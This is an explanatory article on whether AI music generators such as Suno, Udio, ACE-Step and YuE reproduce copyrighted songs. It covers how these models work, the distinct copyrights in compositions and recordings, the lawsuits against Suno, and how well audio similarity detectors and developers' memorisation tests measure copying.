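# Copying of copyrighted songs by AI music generators, and what it does to musicians' trust

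## How AI music generators work and what counts as copying a song

AI music generators are programs that turn a short written request into a finished recording. The two best-known services are Suno, which opened to the public in December 2023, and Udio, which followed in April 2024. A user types a description such as "slow country waltz, female singer", can add lyrics or audio, and gets back a song with vocals and instruments. Developers need a very large collection of existing music to build such a system. Suno described showing its program millions of recordings to derive statistical patterns from them in an October 2026 court filing, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

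One fear among musicians is that an AI music generator will reproduce their songs for strangers. *Poseidon v Suno* (2026), a complaint over the music of the duo The American Dollar, accuses Suno of reproducing the duo's songs. Radio Facts reports that a band member bought a Suno subscription in September 2024 and asked for songs that sounded like the band's own tracks. The complaint alleges "indisputable similarities" between the results and the originals.

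The other fear is that a musician who uses the tool in good faith will release a track that copies someone else's song. Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Encoder* that the developers of ACE-Step, a freely downloadable song generator, warn users of "unintentional copyright infringement". A user who has never heard the original is unlikely to notice the copying.

### From recordings to a model, and from a prompt to a track

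Digital audio is a list of numbers, with tens of thousands for every second of sound. Most generators work on a much shorter, compressed version of that list, which an encoder produces, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, trace most current systems to two families, token models and diffusion models.

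A token model treats music roughly as a chatbot treats text. MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, is the standard example. Its encoder divides every second of audio into 50 frames and turns each frame into four tokens, with 2,048 possible values for each token. The first token approximates the frame, and the other three correct the approximation. That makes 200 tokens for each second of music, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip.

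During training, the program takes a recording and its description and, at each point in the recording, computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its predictions) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens, description) over the whole collection, which for MusicGen was about 20,000 hours of licensed music. To generate music, the program uses the user's prompt as the description, draws tokens according to the probabilities, adds them to the sequence and repeats. MusicGen staggers its four streams of tokens so it can predict them in parallel, which means a 30-second clip takes 1,503 steps instead of 6,000.

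A diffusion model compresses a music clip into a block of continuous numbers, h₀, and learns to remove noise. In training, the program mixes the block with random noise ε to get hₜ = αₜh₀ + σₜε, where t sets the noise level. The network receives the noisy block, t and the clip's description, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, revising the whole clip each time. To make the output follow the prompt, developers randomly leave out descriptions during training, so the network learns to predict both with and without them. During generation, the program computes both predictions and shifts the unprompted one in the direction of the prompted one. A larger shift makes the music match the prompt more closely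 but reduces variety. Many newer systems use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to music.

Both designs generate music using only the weights learned in training, without looking up stored audio files. But the training target is always the actual recording. A token model that gave probability 1 to each successive token of a song would score perfectly on that song and could also reproduce it.

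Memorisation occurs when a model stores a particular training item so that someone can extract it, exactly or nearly. Replication occurs when an output contains material that matches a particular training item. Replication is a sign of memorisation, but a model may memorise a song that no user ever gets it to reproduce.

Lyrics-to-song models also take lyrics as input. YuE, an open token model from 2025, puts the lyrics in the same sequence as the music and predicts vocals and accompaniment as separate tracks of tokens. ACE-Step 1.5 generates its audio by diffusion. Separate encoders turn the lyrics, the style description and, if the user supplies one, a reference recording into lists of numbers. The diffusion network uses these through cross-attention, which lets each stretch of audio depend more on some parts of the input than on others. An optional language model can first use the lyrics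 to write a plan with a style description, a tempo and a key. Suno and Udio have not published their designs, so people outside the companies don't know which of these methods they use.

Lyrics matter a good deal for copying because they are far more precise than a description of style. A description like "slow country waltz" fits thousands of recordings, and *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) explains that outputs guided by text tend toward the average of whatever fits. A full verse of a published song may fit exactly one item in the training data.

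Vohra and colleagues measured how much lyrics alone reveal about the artist inside the music generator ACE-Step 1.5. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, with no style description and with the artists' own names disguised. They then trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from the activity inside the model's lyric encoder. It was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 1% for chance and 8.5% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. Much less of this information reached the generated audio, from which a classifier picked the right artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. The songs used to train ACE-Step are undocumented, so the researchers could only choose songs likely to be among them.

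### Five kinds of resemblance

"It sounds like my song" can mean at least five things, which are easier to distinguish with an invented example. Tom Alder writes the words and music of "Gravel Tuesday". June Pickett records it for a small label in 2012, as a slow waltz with pedal steel guitar and a chorus that leaps up an octave on its first word. Ten years later, a company trains its music generator on data that includes the recording, and a stranger asks the generator for a country song.

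The generator might copy the audio exactly, returning Pickett's own performance, including her breath before the chorus and the squeak of a finger on a string. Or it might re-create the melody and harmony in a new recording, where a man sings different words over a drum machine, faster and in another key, but the chorus melody makes the same leap over the same chord progression. A cover band also re-creates the melody and harmony, but it keeps the lyrics too.

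Alder's words could also turn up on an unrelated tune, which is reproduction of lyrics. If the stranger typed in the verse, its presence in the track isn't evidence that the model memorized it. But if the track also has Alder's tune, which the stranger didn't supply, that is strong evidence that the model memorized the tune.

A generator might imitate Pickett's voice, producing a song she never recorded in a voice that listeners take for hers. It might also imitate only a style, such as a slow waltz with pedal steel and a rueful singer that matches no song in particular. Country musicians have long imitated one another's styles in this way.

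Real outputs can resemble a song in one way but not in others. Vohra and colleagues tested ACE-Step with and without its planning step, using a program that recognises cover versions. The program ranked the original among the ten closest of 2,000 recordings for 5.5% of outputs with the planner on and 2.2% with it off, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. But the artist was, if anything, slightly harder to identify from the sound with the planner on. Listening informally, the researchers heard more of the original's music and structure with the planner on, often with the wrong voice, gender or instruments. These outputs sound like covers, but the researchers left a systematic test of this for later.

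The hardest distinction to make is between a re-created melody and a shared style. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which describes a system that writes notes instead of audio, offers a workable test that compares the output with the two training melodies closest to it. If the output is extremely close to the first and clearly different from the second, the model has probably reproduced the first. If the output is moderately and about equally close to dozens of melodies, it more likely uses patterns common to the genre. The test can miss copies of famous songs, because if the training data contains thirty covers of the same tune, the second-closest melody will be nearly as close as the first.

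### Two copyrights in one track

American law attaches two copyrights to "Gravel Tuesday". One covers the composition, which includes the melody, harmony and words. The other covers only the sound recording of Pickett's 2012 performance. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* explains that publishers typically own compositions and labels own recordings. In its example, "Johnny B. Goode", Universal Music Group owns Chuck Berry's recording, but its rights in that recording do not cover the hundreds of other versions. Independent musicians often hold both copyrights.

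Direct proof of copying is rare, so a claimant in the United States usually shows that the maker of the new work had access to the old one and that the new work is substantially similar to the old one's protected expression. Access matters because copyright does not forbid two people from independently writing the same tune. With a music generator, the natural way to show access is to establish that the song was in the training data, which can be hard to check. Of 105 systems that Modrzejewski and colleagues catalogued, 43, including Suno and Udio, describe their data only as in-house or web-collected, or do not describe it at all. PayAuthors reports that Suno has admitted in court to taking training audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP, which makes access easier to argue for anything posted there.

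Substantial similarity requires comparing two actual works. McBrearty (2026), in *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It*, describes infringement as a "Song B" taking enough protectable expression from an earlier "Song A". A waltz rhythm or a pedal steel guitar is not protectable expression. Song A's presence in the training data is not enough either, as Suno (2025) argued in a court brief citing three rulings in cases against other AI companies. Suno is a litigant, but the courts have largely agreed on this point. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, reported in May that judges were still requiring plausible allegations of similarity.

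In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let country singer Tony Justice proceed with a claim over Suno's outputs, even though Justice had not identified any that resembled his own songs. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) explains that the judge found copies of Justice's work plausible because the complaint listed around 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs and cited remarks by Suno's chief executive about replicating real artists' vocals and songs. The judge did not decide whether such copies exist, calling that "a question for another day", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*.

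McBrearty, a forensic musicologist, considers the inference weak because "Johnny B. Goode" appears in the training data as covers, live versions, karaoke tracks and guitar lessons, while an independent country record may appear only once. His musical objection is a good one, but it does less to undermine the ruling, which only allowed the parties to start gathering evidence.

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a recording, unlike the owner of a composition, has no claim against a new recording that consists entirely of independently made sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A tribute band can therefore release a note-perfect "Gravel Tuesday" with a licence for Alder's composition and no permission from the label. Suno argues that its outputs cannot infringe any recording because its tool generates only new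 sounds and never pastes in samples.

Technically, that description fits both families of model, since a decoder synthesises every output afresh. The argument is weakest for exact copying. If the weights hold enough of Pickett's performance to reproduce even the squeak of the string, the result is not obviously "independent" of her recording in the sense Congress meant in 1976.

The same output therefore gives different people different claims. The table assumes that nobody licensed the track and sets aside any fair use defence.

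| What the track contains | Alder or his publisher | The label | Pickett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickett's recording itself | Claim on the composition | Claim on the recording, which Suno disputes in principle | Possible claim over her voice |
| Alder's melody and chords, newly performed | Claim on the composition | None, under section 114(b) | None |
| Alder's words on a new tune | Claim on the composition | None | None |
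| Pickett's voice on a new song | None | None | Possible claim over her voice |
| The style alone | None | None | None |

So if the generator produces a new, nearly perfect rendition of the song, Alder has a strong case over the output and the label has none. Labels have a stronger claim over the copies a company makes for training, and their 2024 suit against Suno challenges how the company built its tool. Song owners can sue over outputs directly. Round Hill Music's 2026 suit against Suno lists 500 compositions and, so far, no recordings, although Round Hill asserts rights in 16,873 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. In Germany, the songwriters' society GEMA won at first instance against Suno over compositions, and the court found outputs "substantially similar to the original works", according to Simmons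 & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*.

Voices fall outside both copyrights, so singers rely on other laws, such as state rights over a person's likeness. The Chicks and 15 other artists have joined the songwriter Jason Isbell's class action against Suno over AI voiceprints and likenesses (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Much then depends on whether a prompt containing Isbell's name produces music in his style, which anyone may use, or an imitation of his voice.

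### Integrity, and three separate questions

When musicians worry about the integrity of a generated track, they are asking whether it is original, whose work is in it, and whether anyone can identify and credit those musicians. A licensed cover of "Gravel Tuesday" is not original, but it has integrity because everyone can see that Alder wrote it. A generated waltz might match no existing song and still draw heavily on recordings whose makers nobody can identify.

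Whether an AI music generator can credit the recordings it uses depends partly on its design. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* describes a generator of single instrument parts that takes recordings as prompts and keeps a record of each one. An audit searched the outputs for copies of training recordings missing from that record and rarely found any. The audit skips bass and drums, its detectors can miss copies, and its result applies only to that model and catalogue. Unlike Suno and Udio, the generator takes no text prompts, so the result is weak evidence about them. Even a good record does not show how much each training recording influenced an output or who should be paid.

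Arguments about copying often mix up questions that need different evidence. Whether a company may lawfully train on songs without permission concerns the copies it makes for training, and depends on rules such as fair use in the United States and the text and data mining exception in Europe. Whether the model's output copies a song is a separate question. Training could be unlawful even if the model never reproduced a song, and a fully licensed model could still reproduce one songwriter's chorus in a song it generates for another.

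The usual technical test of whether a model stores songs is to try to make it reproduce one. If it does, the model has stored that song, but a failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution against treating such a failure as proof that the model can never reproduce protected material.

Measuring how often ordinary users receive a copy requires a sample of ordinary use. Even a hundred examples that someone went looking for can't show the rate. The scale of output also makes the rate easy to misjudge. Suno produces an estimated seven million files a day, according to *Poseidon v Suno*. If one file in 100,000 contained a recognisable copy (a hypothetical rate), Suno would produce 70 copies a day, but any single user would almost certainly never receive one.

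The answers affect one another. Whitford notes that infringing outputs may weaken the argument that training is fair use. But different people care about different answers. Alder has reason to worry if the model stores his song at all, since anyone who types in his lyrics might get it back. A musician about to release a generated track needs to know how often the model copies songs when given prompts like their own.

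## How copying is measured in audio

A program can check whether a chatbot has copied a paragraph by searching the training text for the same string of words, but exact matching rarely works for music. If a generator re-created "Gravel Tuesday" a semitone higher and slightly faster, listeners would still recognise the song, but almost every number in the audio file would differ from those in Pickett's recording. A new singer or arrangement would change the numbers even more. A useful comparison has to ignore these differences and still distinguish one song from another.

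Comparing tokens is the closest equivalent to a text search, but it works badly. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* evaluated a test that flags an output when at least 80% of its coarsest tokens match those of a training recording at the same positions. Of the 171 outputs tested, listeners had confirmed 32 as copies. The test flagged four outputs, none of which was a copy.

### Fingerprints, spectrograms and embeddings

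An audio fingerprint, the technique behind Shazam, is a compact summary of the fine acoustic detail in a short stretch of sound, used to identify one particular recording. In *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested several fingerprinting models on ten-second clips from a library of about 116,000 tracks. The best model ranked the right track first for 97.4% of unaltered clips, but for only 48.8% of clips that the researchers had altered, mostly by changing their pitch or speed. A quarter of the altered clips kept their original pitch and speed, so the rate for the others was probably about a third.

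The same model was useless for finding other versions of a song, scoring 0.010 on a scale where 1 means that all the versions come at the top of the results. Fingerprint checks, including those a company uses as a safeguard, could therefore catch a generator that returned Pickett's own performance but would miss a new performance of Alder's tune. They might even miss a close copy of Pickett's performance, because generators don't usually reproduce the low-level detail that fingerprints depend on, as Barnett, Flores García and Pardo (2024) note in *Exploring Musical Roots*.

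A spectrogram is a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Two renditions of a passage that line up in pitch and time produce similar spectrograms, even if the fine detail differs. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that Bralios and colleagues found comparing spectrograms more reliable than comparing embeddings for spotting memorised audio. But a change of key shifts the whole chart up or down and a change of tempo stretches it, so a direct comparison can miss a copy that a listener would notice.

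An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a piece of audio. CLAP, a widely used embedding model, was trained on recordings paired with written descriptions, and it produces similar embeddings for a recording and a description that match. Programs usually compare two recordings by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

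CLAP recognises identical audio well but is poor at recognising different versions of the same song. In the test by Araz and colleagues, it ranked the right track first for 84.5% of unaltered clips but scored only 0.019 at finding other versions. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, it found one of the 32 confirmed copies, and nearly everything it flagged was unrelated to the supposed original. The researchers attribute this to timbre, the characteristic sound of an instrument or voice. Two slow waltzes with pedal steel could get a high CLAP score even if their melodies were unrelated.

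### Version-matching models

Version-matching models are trained on covers, live takes and remixes of the same songs. Training moves the embeddings of versions of the same song closer together and those of different songs further apart, so key, tempo and voice come to have little effect on the embeddings. CLEWS, one of the strongest of these models, turns each 20-second segment into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. It scored 0.628 at finding versions in the library, compared with 0.010 for the best fingerprinting model.

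CLEWS also found 22 of the 32 confirmed copies in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, and the researchers' own version-matching model, musicDNA, found 29. This was an easy test, though. In 31 of the 32 cases, the output matched both the tune and the timbre of the recording that the researchers had supplied as a prompt, which was also in the training data under a second entry. The test also left out any copy that all four of the study's search models, including CLEWS and musicDNA, had missed.

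Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, took 20-second extracts from songs in real plagiarism disputes and altered the pitch or tempo of some with ordinary software. They also gave the extracts to three AI generators as audio guidance, along with text prompts unrelated to the original style. Their basic detector, which declares a match when the distance between two CLEWS embeddings falls below a threshold, detected 95% of the originals with altered pitch or tempo, 31% of the human-made plagiarism and only 15% of the AI re-creations.

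The 15% may understate what CLEWS can do. The benchmark counts every AI output as a copy because the generator started from the original, even if the output kept little of the song. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about low counts of copies from models like CLEWS, including the one Vohra and colleagues reported for ACE-Step.

Reducing the comparison to a single distance also discards information. Koutsikos and colleagues trained a second detector on how much the two embeddings differ in each dimension, and it found 57% of the AI re-creations. About a quarter of its detections in that category were false positives.

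### Melody-aware detectors

Go and Kim (2026) argue in *Music Plagiarism Detection* that plagiarism detection needs its own methods, because someone can copy only a chorus, or take a melody and change every instrument. Cover matching often compares whole songs, so it can miss a short borrowed passage. Fingerprinting relies on the acoustic signal, which changes when another band plays the tune.

Their system cuts each song into four-bar segments and transcribes the melody and chords. It then scores pairs of segments for similarity in notes, rhythm and harmony. Users can see which bars matched and why, which makes mistakes easier to spot. In one test, the system matched a passage from Sheryl Crow's version of "Gold Dust Woman" with the Beatles' "Tomorrow Never Knows" because their rhythms were similar. It was also much worse than specialised models at finding covers, scoring 0.475 while the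 best scored 0.933.

In *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise melodies directly from audio. They started with 1,568 instrumental pieces stored as notes and made three variations of each, keeping the melody while changing instruments, breaking up chords, removing parts and shifting the key and tempo. They trained the network on sets of three segments: an anchor a, a variation p with the same melody, and a segment n from another piece. Training minimised the loss max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0), where d is the distance between the network's embeddings of two segments. The loss is zero when the unrelated segment is at least one unit further from the anchor than the variation is.

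To compare two full pieces, the detector scores every ten-second segment of one against every segment of the other. It reports plagiarism if more than 20% of the segments in each piece have a match. It was 97% accurate on a test set of variations made in the same way, where half the pairs were related. It found nearly all the related pairs, but also labeled 6% of the unrelated pairs as similar.

The network may have learned more than melody. Related pieces matched across long stretches, where a pure melody detector should have matched only where the tune recurred. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network also responds to musical texture. Occasionally one segment matched every segment of an unrelated piece. *SSIMuse* (2025), which proposes a similarity measure for written notes, describes the performance of such neural detectors outside their training material as uncertain. This network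 was trained on artificial variations of instrumental pieces, which differ greatly from a Suno track with vocals.

### Human listening

People can judge what two pieces of music have in common, which a single score can't show. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, three listeners heard each flagged output next to its supposed original, without knowing which detector had flagged it. By majority vote, they distinguished copied recordings from copied compositions, and both from pairs that shared only something commonplace, such as a stock chord progression.

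The listeners also wrote the study, so they had an interest in how well their own detector did. The larger limitation is that comparing thousands of outputs with a full training catalogue by ear would take too long, so people usually hear only the outputs a program has selected, and not any copies it missed.

### MiRA: inserting known amounts of copied music

Testing a similarity metric requires examples where the amount of copying is known. In *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024) made such examples by splicing pieces of one song into another. They called the resulting tool MiRA (Music Replication Assessment).

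The researchers used 30-second Spotify previews of songs in six genres: heavy metal, afrobeats, techno, dub, cumbia and bolero. In each genre, 400 songs represented the training data and another 400 supplied the music around the copied passage. They inserted 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% or 50% of a training clip (1.5 to 15 seconds) at a random point in a song from the second set. They made ten mixtures per song at each level, 120,000 in all. As a baseline, they compared the 400 training songs in each genre with one another.

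| Metric | What it compares | Response to inserted copies |
|---|---|---|
| CoverID | Pitch content, after aligning the two clips | Detected 10% in every genre and 5% in three; similarity rose with the amount copied |
| KL divergence | The probabilities an audio classifier gives to labels for each clip | Differed from the baseline at 5%, but barely varied with the amount |
| CLAP | Embeddings learned from audio and text | Detected 5%; similarity rose with the amount |
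| DEfNet | Embeddings learned for music similarity | Detected 5%; similarity rose with the amount |
| FAD | The overall distribution of CLAP embeddings in two sets of clips | Failed: the baseline looked more similar than the copies |

KL divergence had a further problem in dub, where the baseline songs scored as more alike on average (0.757, where lower is closer) than the pairs that shared copied audio (0.862). The released tool keeps KL divergence and drops FAD, although Batlle-Roca and colleagues say FAD might work with different embeddings.

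Here, "detected" means only that scores for a whole group of copies differed from the baseline by a statistically significant amount. With thousands of pairs in each group, a small shift in scores can be significant even if many unrelated pairs still score higher than many copies. So although CLAP responds to 1.5 seconds of copying, it may not be able to identify a single track with that much copied music. MiRA leaves the choice of threshold to the user, and its developers recommend also scoring a control group of similar songs that the generator never trained on.

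The experiment also tested only exact copies, and the researchers acknowledge that fingerprinting might have found these too. They did not change the pitch of the inserted passages or add reverberation, and none of the music came from an AI generator. CLAP's good result therefore does not contradict its failure on cover versions.

### Finding the closest training songs

Barnett and colleagues worked with VampNet, a generator that continues or fills in music that the user supplies. It had trained on 795,000 songs. The researchers drew 5 million three-second clips from those songs and computed embeddings of them with CLAP and with CLMR, a model that learned from music alone. They could then search for the training clips with the highest cosine similarity to any given output.

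They first checked the scores against human hearing. For each embedding, 150 people recruited online heard a target clip and two others from different bands of similarity, and chose which of the two sounded more like the target. Listeners chose a clip from the highest band 97.4% of the time with CLAP and 93.2% with CLMR. Between the two middle bands, they agreed with the scores a little over 70% of the time.

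The researchers then generated 10,000 pieces from 1,000 prompts. Of these pieces, 32% had a CLMR similarity of 0.875 or more to at least one training clip. That value was the centre of the highest band in the listening test. Only 0.9% of the pieces reached 0.955. Barnett and colleagues concluded that small sets of training songs were "highly influential" on at least 30% of the outputs.

A high similarity score is not enough to show copying. In the listening test, clips with higher scores tended to sound more alike, but two clips can sound alike without sharing a melody or one having influenced the other. In the study's preprint, Barnett and colleagues also searched for matches to random clips from the training songs. The fifth-closest match had an average CLMR similarity of 0.872, almost exactly the threshold, while even the closest match to VampNet's outputs averaged only 0.846. The outputs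 were, if anything, less similar to the training music than pieces of that music were to one another, although some of the close matches may have come from the same song.

The researchers also retrained VampNet on just 30,550 songs. The average similarity to the closest clip rose only from 0.846 to 0.850, as one would expect if the score mostly reflected how alike short pieces of music are in general.

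A song influenced an output if the output would have been different without that song in the training data. Checking this directly means retraining the model without the song, which *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* notes is rarely practical at scale. An output might resemble "Gravel Tuesday" because the model learned from an older waltz that Alder also knew. Pickett's recording might also have helped the model learn how pedal steel sounds, even if no output comes close to her song.

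The study also shows that copying is harder to detect by searching a large collection than by comparing averages. When the researchers spliced two three-second clips together, CLAP needed more than 80% of the original to rank it consistently among the closest matches, while CLMR needed 50–60%. In MiRA, a 5% copy was enough to shift CLAP's scores across a group.

### Why a good detector still produces false matches

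In an invented example, a musician generates a track and compares it with a million existing songs, using a detector that wrongly matches only one unrelated pair in 100,000. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10. The chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰, or less than one in 20,000, so the detector would flag almost every track, however original.

If one of the million songs is the source of a copied chorus and the detector finds it, the musician gets about eleven matches, one of which is right. That is still useful, since a person can listen to eleven songs but not to a million. However, a single match does not prove copying, and the total number of matches is not a rate of copying. Suno produces an estimated seven million files each day, for which the same detector would return 70 million false matches.

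Raising the threshold reduces false matches. If the detector wrongly matched one pair in ten million, a track compared with a million songs would get a false match about one time in ten. But a stricter threshold also misses more real copies, starting with those that score lowest, such as a familiar melody in a new arrangement. A low count of copies is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the threshold and the share of known copies the detector finds at that setting.

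Actual detectors can have far higher error rates than the one in this example. If the 6% rate that Lu and colleagues measured on unrelated pairs held for a million songs, one track would get 60,000 false matches. This problem can be hard to see in benchmark results because benchmarks contain so many real copies. About a third of the pairs in the benchmark by Koutsikos and colleagues are copies, whereas a search of a large catalogue might contain one copy or none. If three out of four matches that a detector reports on the benchmark are correct, nearly all the matches it reports in such a search would still be false.

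Go and Kim found that searches for a matching passage became less accurate as the library grew. Their transcription-based method placed the right passage among its top ten results 29.6% of the time when it searched about 150 segments, but only 15.4% of the time when it searched about 25,000 segments, drawn from only 174 pieces of music. A neural network's rate fell from 51.0% to 7.9%.

Researchers listen to flagged outputs to find out which matches are real. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* set each search model's threshold at the score that flagged the top 5% of outputs made from prompts outside the training data. Listeners then rejected 30 of the 59 outputs flagged by musicDNA, the most accurate detector in the study.

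### A high score and legal similarity

Even a correct match doesn't settle whether anyone infringed copyright. A licensed cover of "Gravel Tuesday" is lawful but should score very high. Two songs might also score high because they share a common chord progression and drum pattern, which nobody owns. Conversely, a generator might take Alder's distinctive chorus and surround it with three minutes of new music. The track as a whole would score low, but Alder would have a serious claim.

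Courts also weigh musical features in ways that a general similarity score does not. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 17 plagiarism lawsuits in which melody mattered most, but always in combination with another feature, usually rhythm. There is no agreed numerical standard for how much similarity is too much. In *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to measure melodic similarity in actual disputes. According to Lu and colleagues, most of the 116 court cases in their collection did not end in a finding of infringement: courts denied the claim in 66, the parties settled in 18, and courts found infringement in 32.

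Barnett and colleagues state that their framework "is not meant for the legal domain", and Koutsikos and colleagues present theirs as a way to select cases for expert review. In GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich judges compared the music themselves.

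## What developers found when they checked their own models

Developers can test for copying more thoroughly than outsiders because they have the training recordings, but few have published such tests. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023), a literature review, found that 75 papers on generative music, 97% of those it covered, discussed neither copyright infringement nor memorisation. In October 2026, Modrzejewski and colleagues found that it was still rare for developers to measure memorisation. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* lists six earlier systems with published checks: Jukebox, MusicLM, MusicGen, two versions of Stable Audio, and YuE. The developers of Jukebox, a song generator from 2020, relied on listening. The paper also reports a check of its own generator, MixAudio.

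### Continuing a training clip

MusicLM, a token model from Google, generates music in stages. The first stage predicts "semantic" tokens, which capture broad features such as rhythm and melody, and later stages fill in the sound. *MusicLM* (2023) reports a memorisation test of the first stage only. The researchers picked training clips at random and gave the model a summary of each clip's style and up to ten seconds of its opening. The model then predicted the next five seconds, always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers compared this prediction with the clip's real continuation.

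Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, even after a ten-second opening. The researchers also looked for approximate matches, because different tokens can produce similar sounds. They counted how often each token occurred in the two passages and calculated how much change it would take to turn one set of counts into the other, treating swaps between similar tokens as small changes. About 1% of the continuations passed their threshold for a match, compared with fewer than 0.01% of deliberately mismatched pairs. Longer openings produced more matches, though some occurred when the model received only the style summary.

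The closest of these matches were monotonous, with an average entropy of 1.0 bit, as much variety as two tokens used equally often. An average passage had 4.6 bits, equivalent to about 24 tokens. A songwriter is unlikely to have a claim over a passage as simple as the closest matches. The approximate test also ignores the order of the tokens, so it cannot show that two passages share a tune.

An exact match of semantic tokens matters more to songwriters. When the researchers kept these tokens fixed and generated the sound several times, the results varied in instruments and acoustics but tended to share their rhythm and part of the main melody. Such a match is closer to a new performance of "Gravel Tuesday" than to a copy of Pickett's recording.

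*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) describes a similar experiment on MusicGen with 20,000 training clips. The researchers gave the model each clip's description and an opening of varying length, had it generate five seconds of music, and compared the 250 coarsest tokens of the result with the original's. They counted how many continuations matched at every position and how many matched in at least 80% of positions. The paper plots the rates for three model sizes but does not state them in its account of the experiment.

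The 80% rule depends on exact timing. If a continuation reproduced the original a fiftieth of a second late, every token would be in the wrong position and the rule could miss the copy. This may help explain why the same rule missed all 32 confirmed copies in the MixAudio audit.

Both experiments compared each continuation only with the clip it came from, so they would have missed any copying from other training songs. Google said at the time that it had no plans to release MusicLM, citing the risk of misappropriating creative work. It later offered a public demo limited to instrumental music.

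### Listening to the closest outputs

Stability AI used text prompts to test Stable Audio 2, a diffusion model that generates tracks of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. In *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion*, Evans, Zukowski and colleagues (2024) first looked for repeated recordings in the training data, since models are more likely to memorise these. They found 5,566 repeats among 806,284 files using CLAP similarity.

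They then generated music from the prompts for those recordings and from 586 descriptions of instrumental music outside the training data. They used CLAP to find the 50 outputs closest to any training recording and listened to them. They found no copies in these or in some other outputs they selected, and called the study "exhaustive".

In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on a freely downloadable model that generates up to 47 seconds of audio. In its training data, they found 3,693 repeated recordings from Freesound, a sound library, and 856 from the Free Music Archive. They tried prompts from these repeats and another 11,000 chosen at random from the training data, and again listened to the closest outputs. The only close resemblances were between simple sounds, such as "storm" or "1000Hz", and any two accurate 1,000 Hz tones will sound alike.

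The 11,000 prompts probably included few for complete pieces of music. Only 13,874 of the 486,492 training recordings came from the Free Music Archive, so a random draw of 11,000 would include about 310 of its tracks. However, the training prompts for those tracks could contain the artist, album and title, which is about as direct as a text request for a particular song can be.

How much it proves to find no copies depends on how well CLAP ranks them. Suppose the Stable Audio 2 researchers generated one output for each of 6,152 prompts. If CLAP always ranked copies above other outputs, finding none in the top 50 would mean there were none in the whole set. When a random sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here would be about one in 2,000 for prompts of this kind. But if CLAP ranked copies no better than chance, the top 50 would be equivalent to a random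 sample of 50, and finding no copies would be compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

CLAP usually recognises identical audio, so these checks are reasonable evidence that the models rarely reproduced exact recordings in response to the tested prompts. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models reused melodies in new arrangements. CLAP can miss even close copies, and it missed nearly all of them in the MixAudio audit. That audit used single instrument parts, and full tracks may be easier to tell apart, but nobody tested CLAP on known copies from Stable Audio. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) later treated replication in Stable Audio Open as a problem to reduce.

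### Full songs and single instrument parts

In *YuE*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested their own lyrics-to-song model under conditions that should encourage copying. For each of 1,200 training songs, they gave the model a 30-second clip and the original lyrics. They then compared the outputs with the training songs using ByteCover2, a program that recognises cover versions.

For comparison, YuE's developers also measured similarity in a collection of real covers and a collection of songs grouped by genre. YuE's outputs scored well below the real covers and were only moderately similar even by the standard of the genre collection. Short repeated patterns, mainly percussion loops, sometimes matched. The developers concluded that YuE's design "maintains creativity without plagiarizing".

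The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. The developers reported the distribution of the top 1% of similarity scores but did not report a threshold, a count of copies or a listening test. Their description implies that they compared every training song with every output, for a total of 1.44 million pairs, with 14,400 in the top 1%. Only 1,200 of those 1.44 million pairs match a song with its own output. If YuE had copied 100 of the songs, those 100 pairs would make up at most 0.7% of the reported scores and would barely change the average.

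ByteCover2 also compares whole songs, so it might have given a low score to a track with a copied chorus and new verses. The developers chose it over a later version that specialises in shorter segments.

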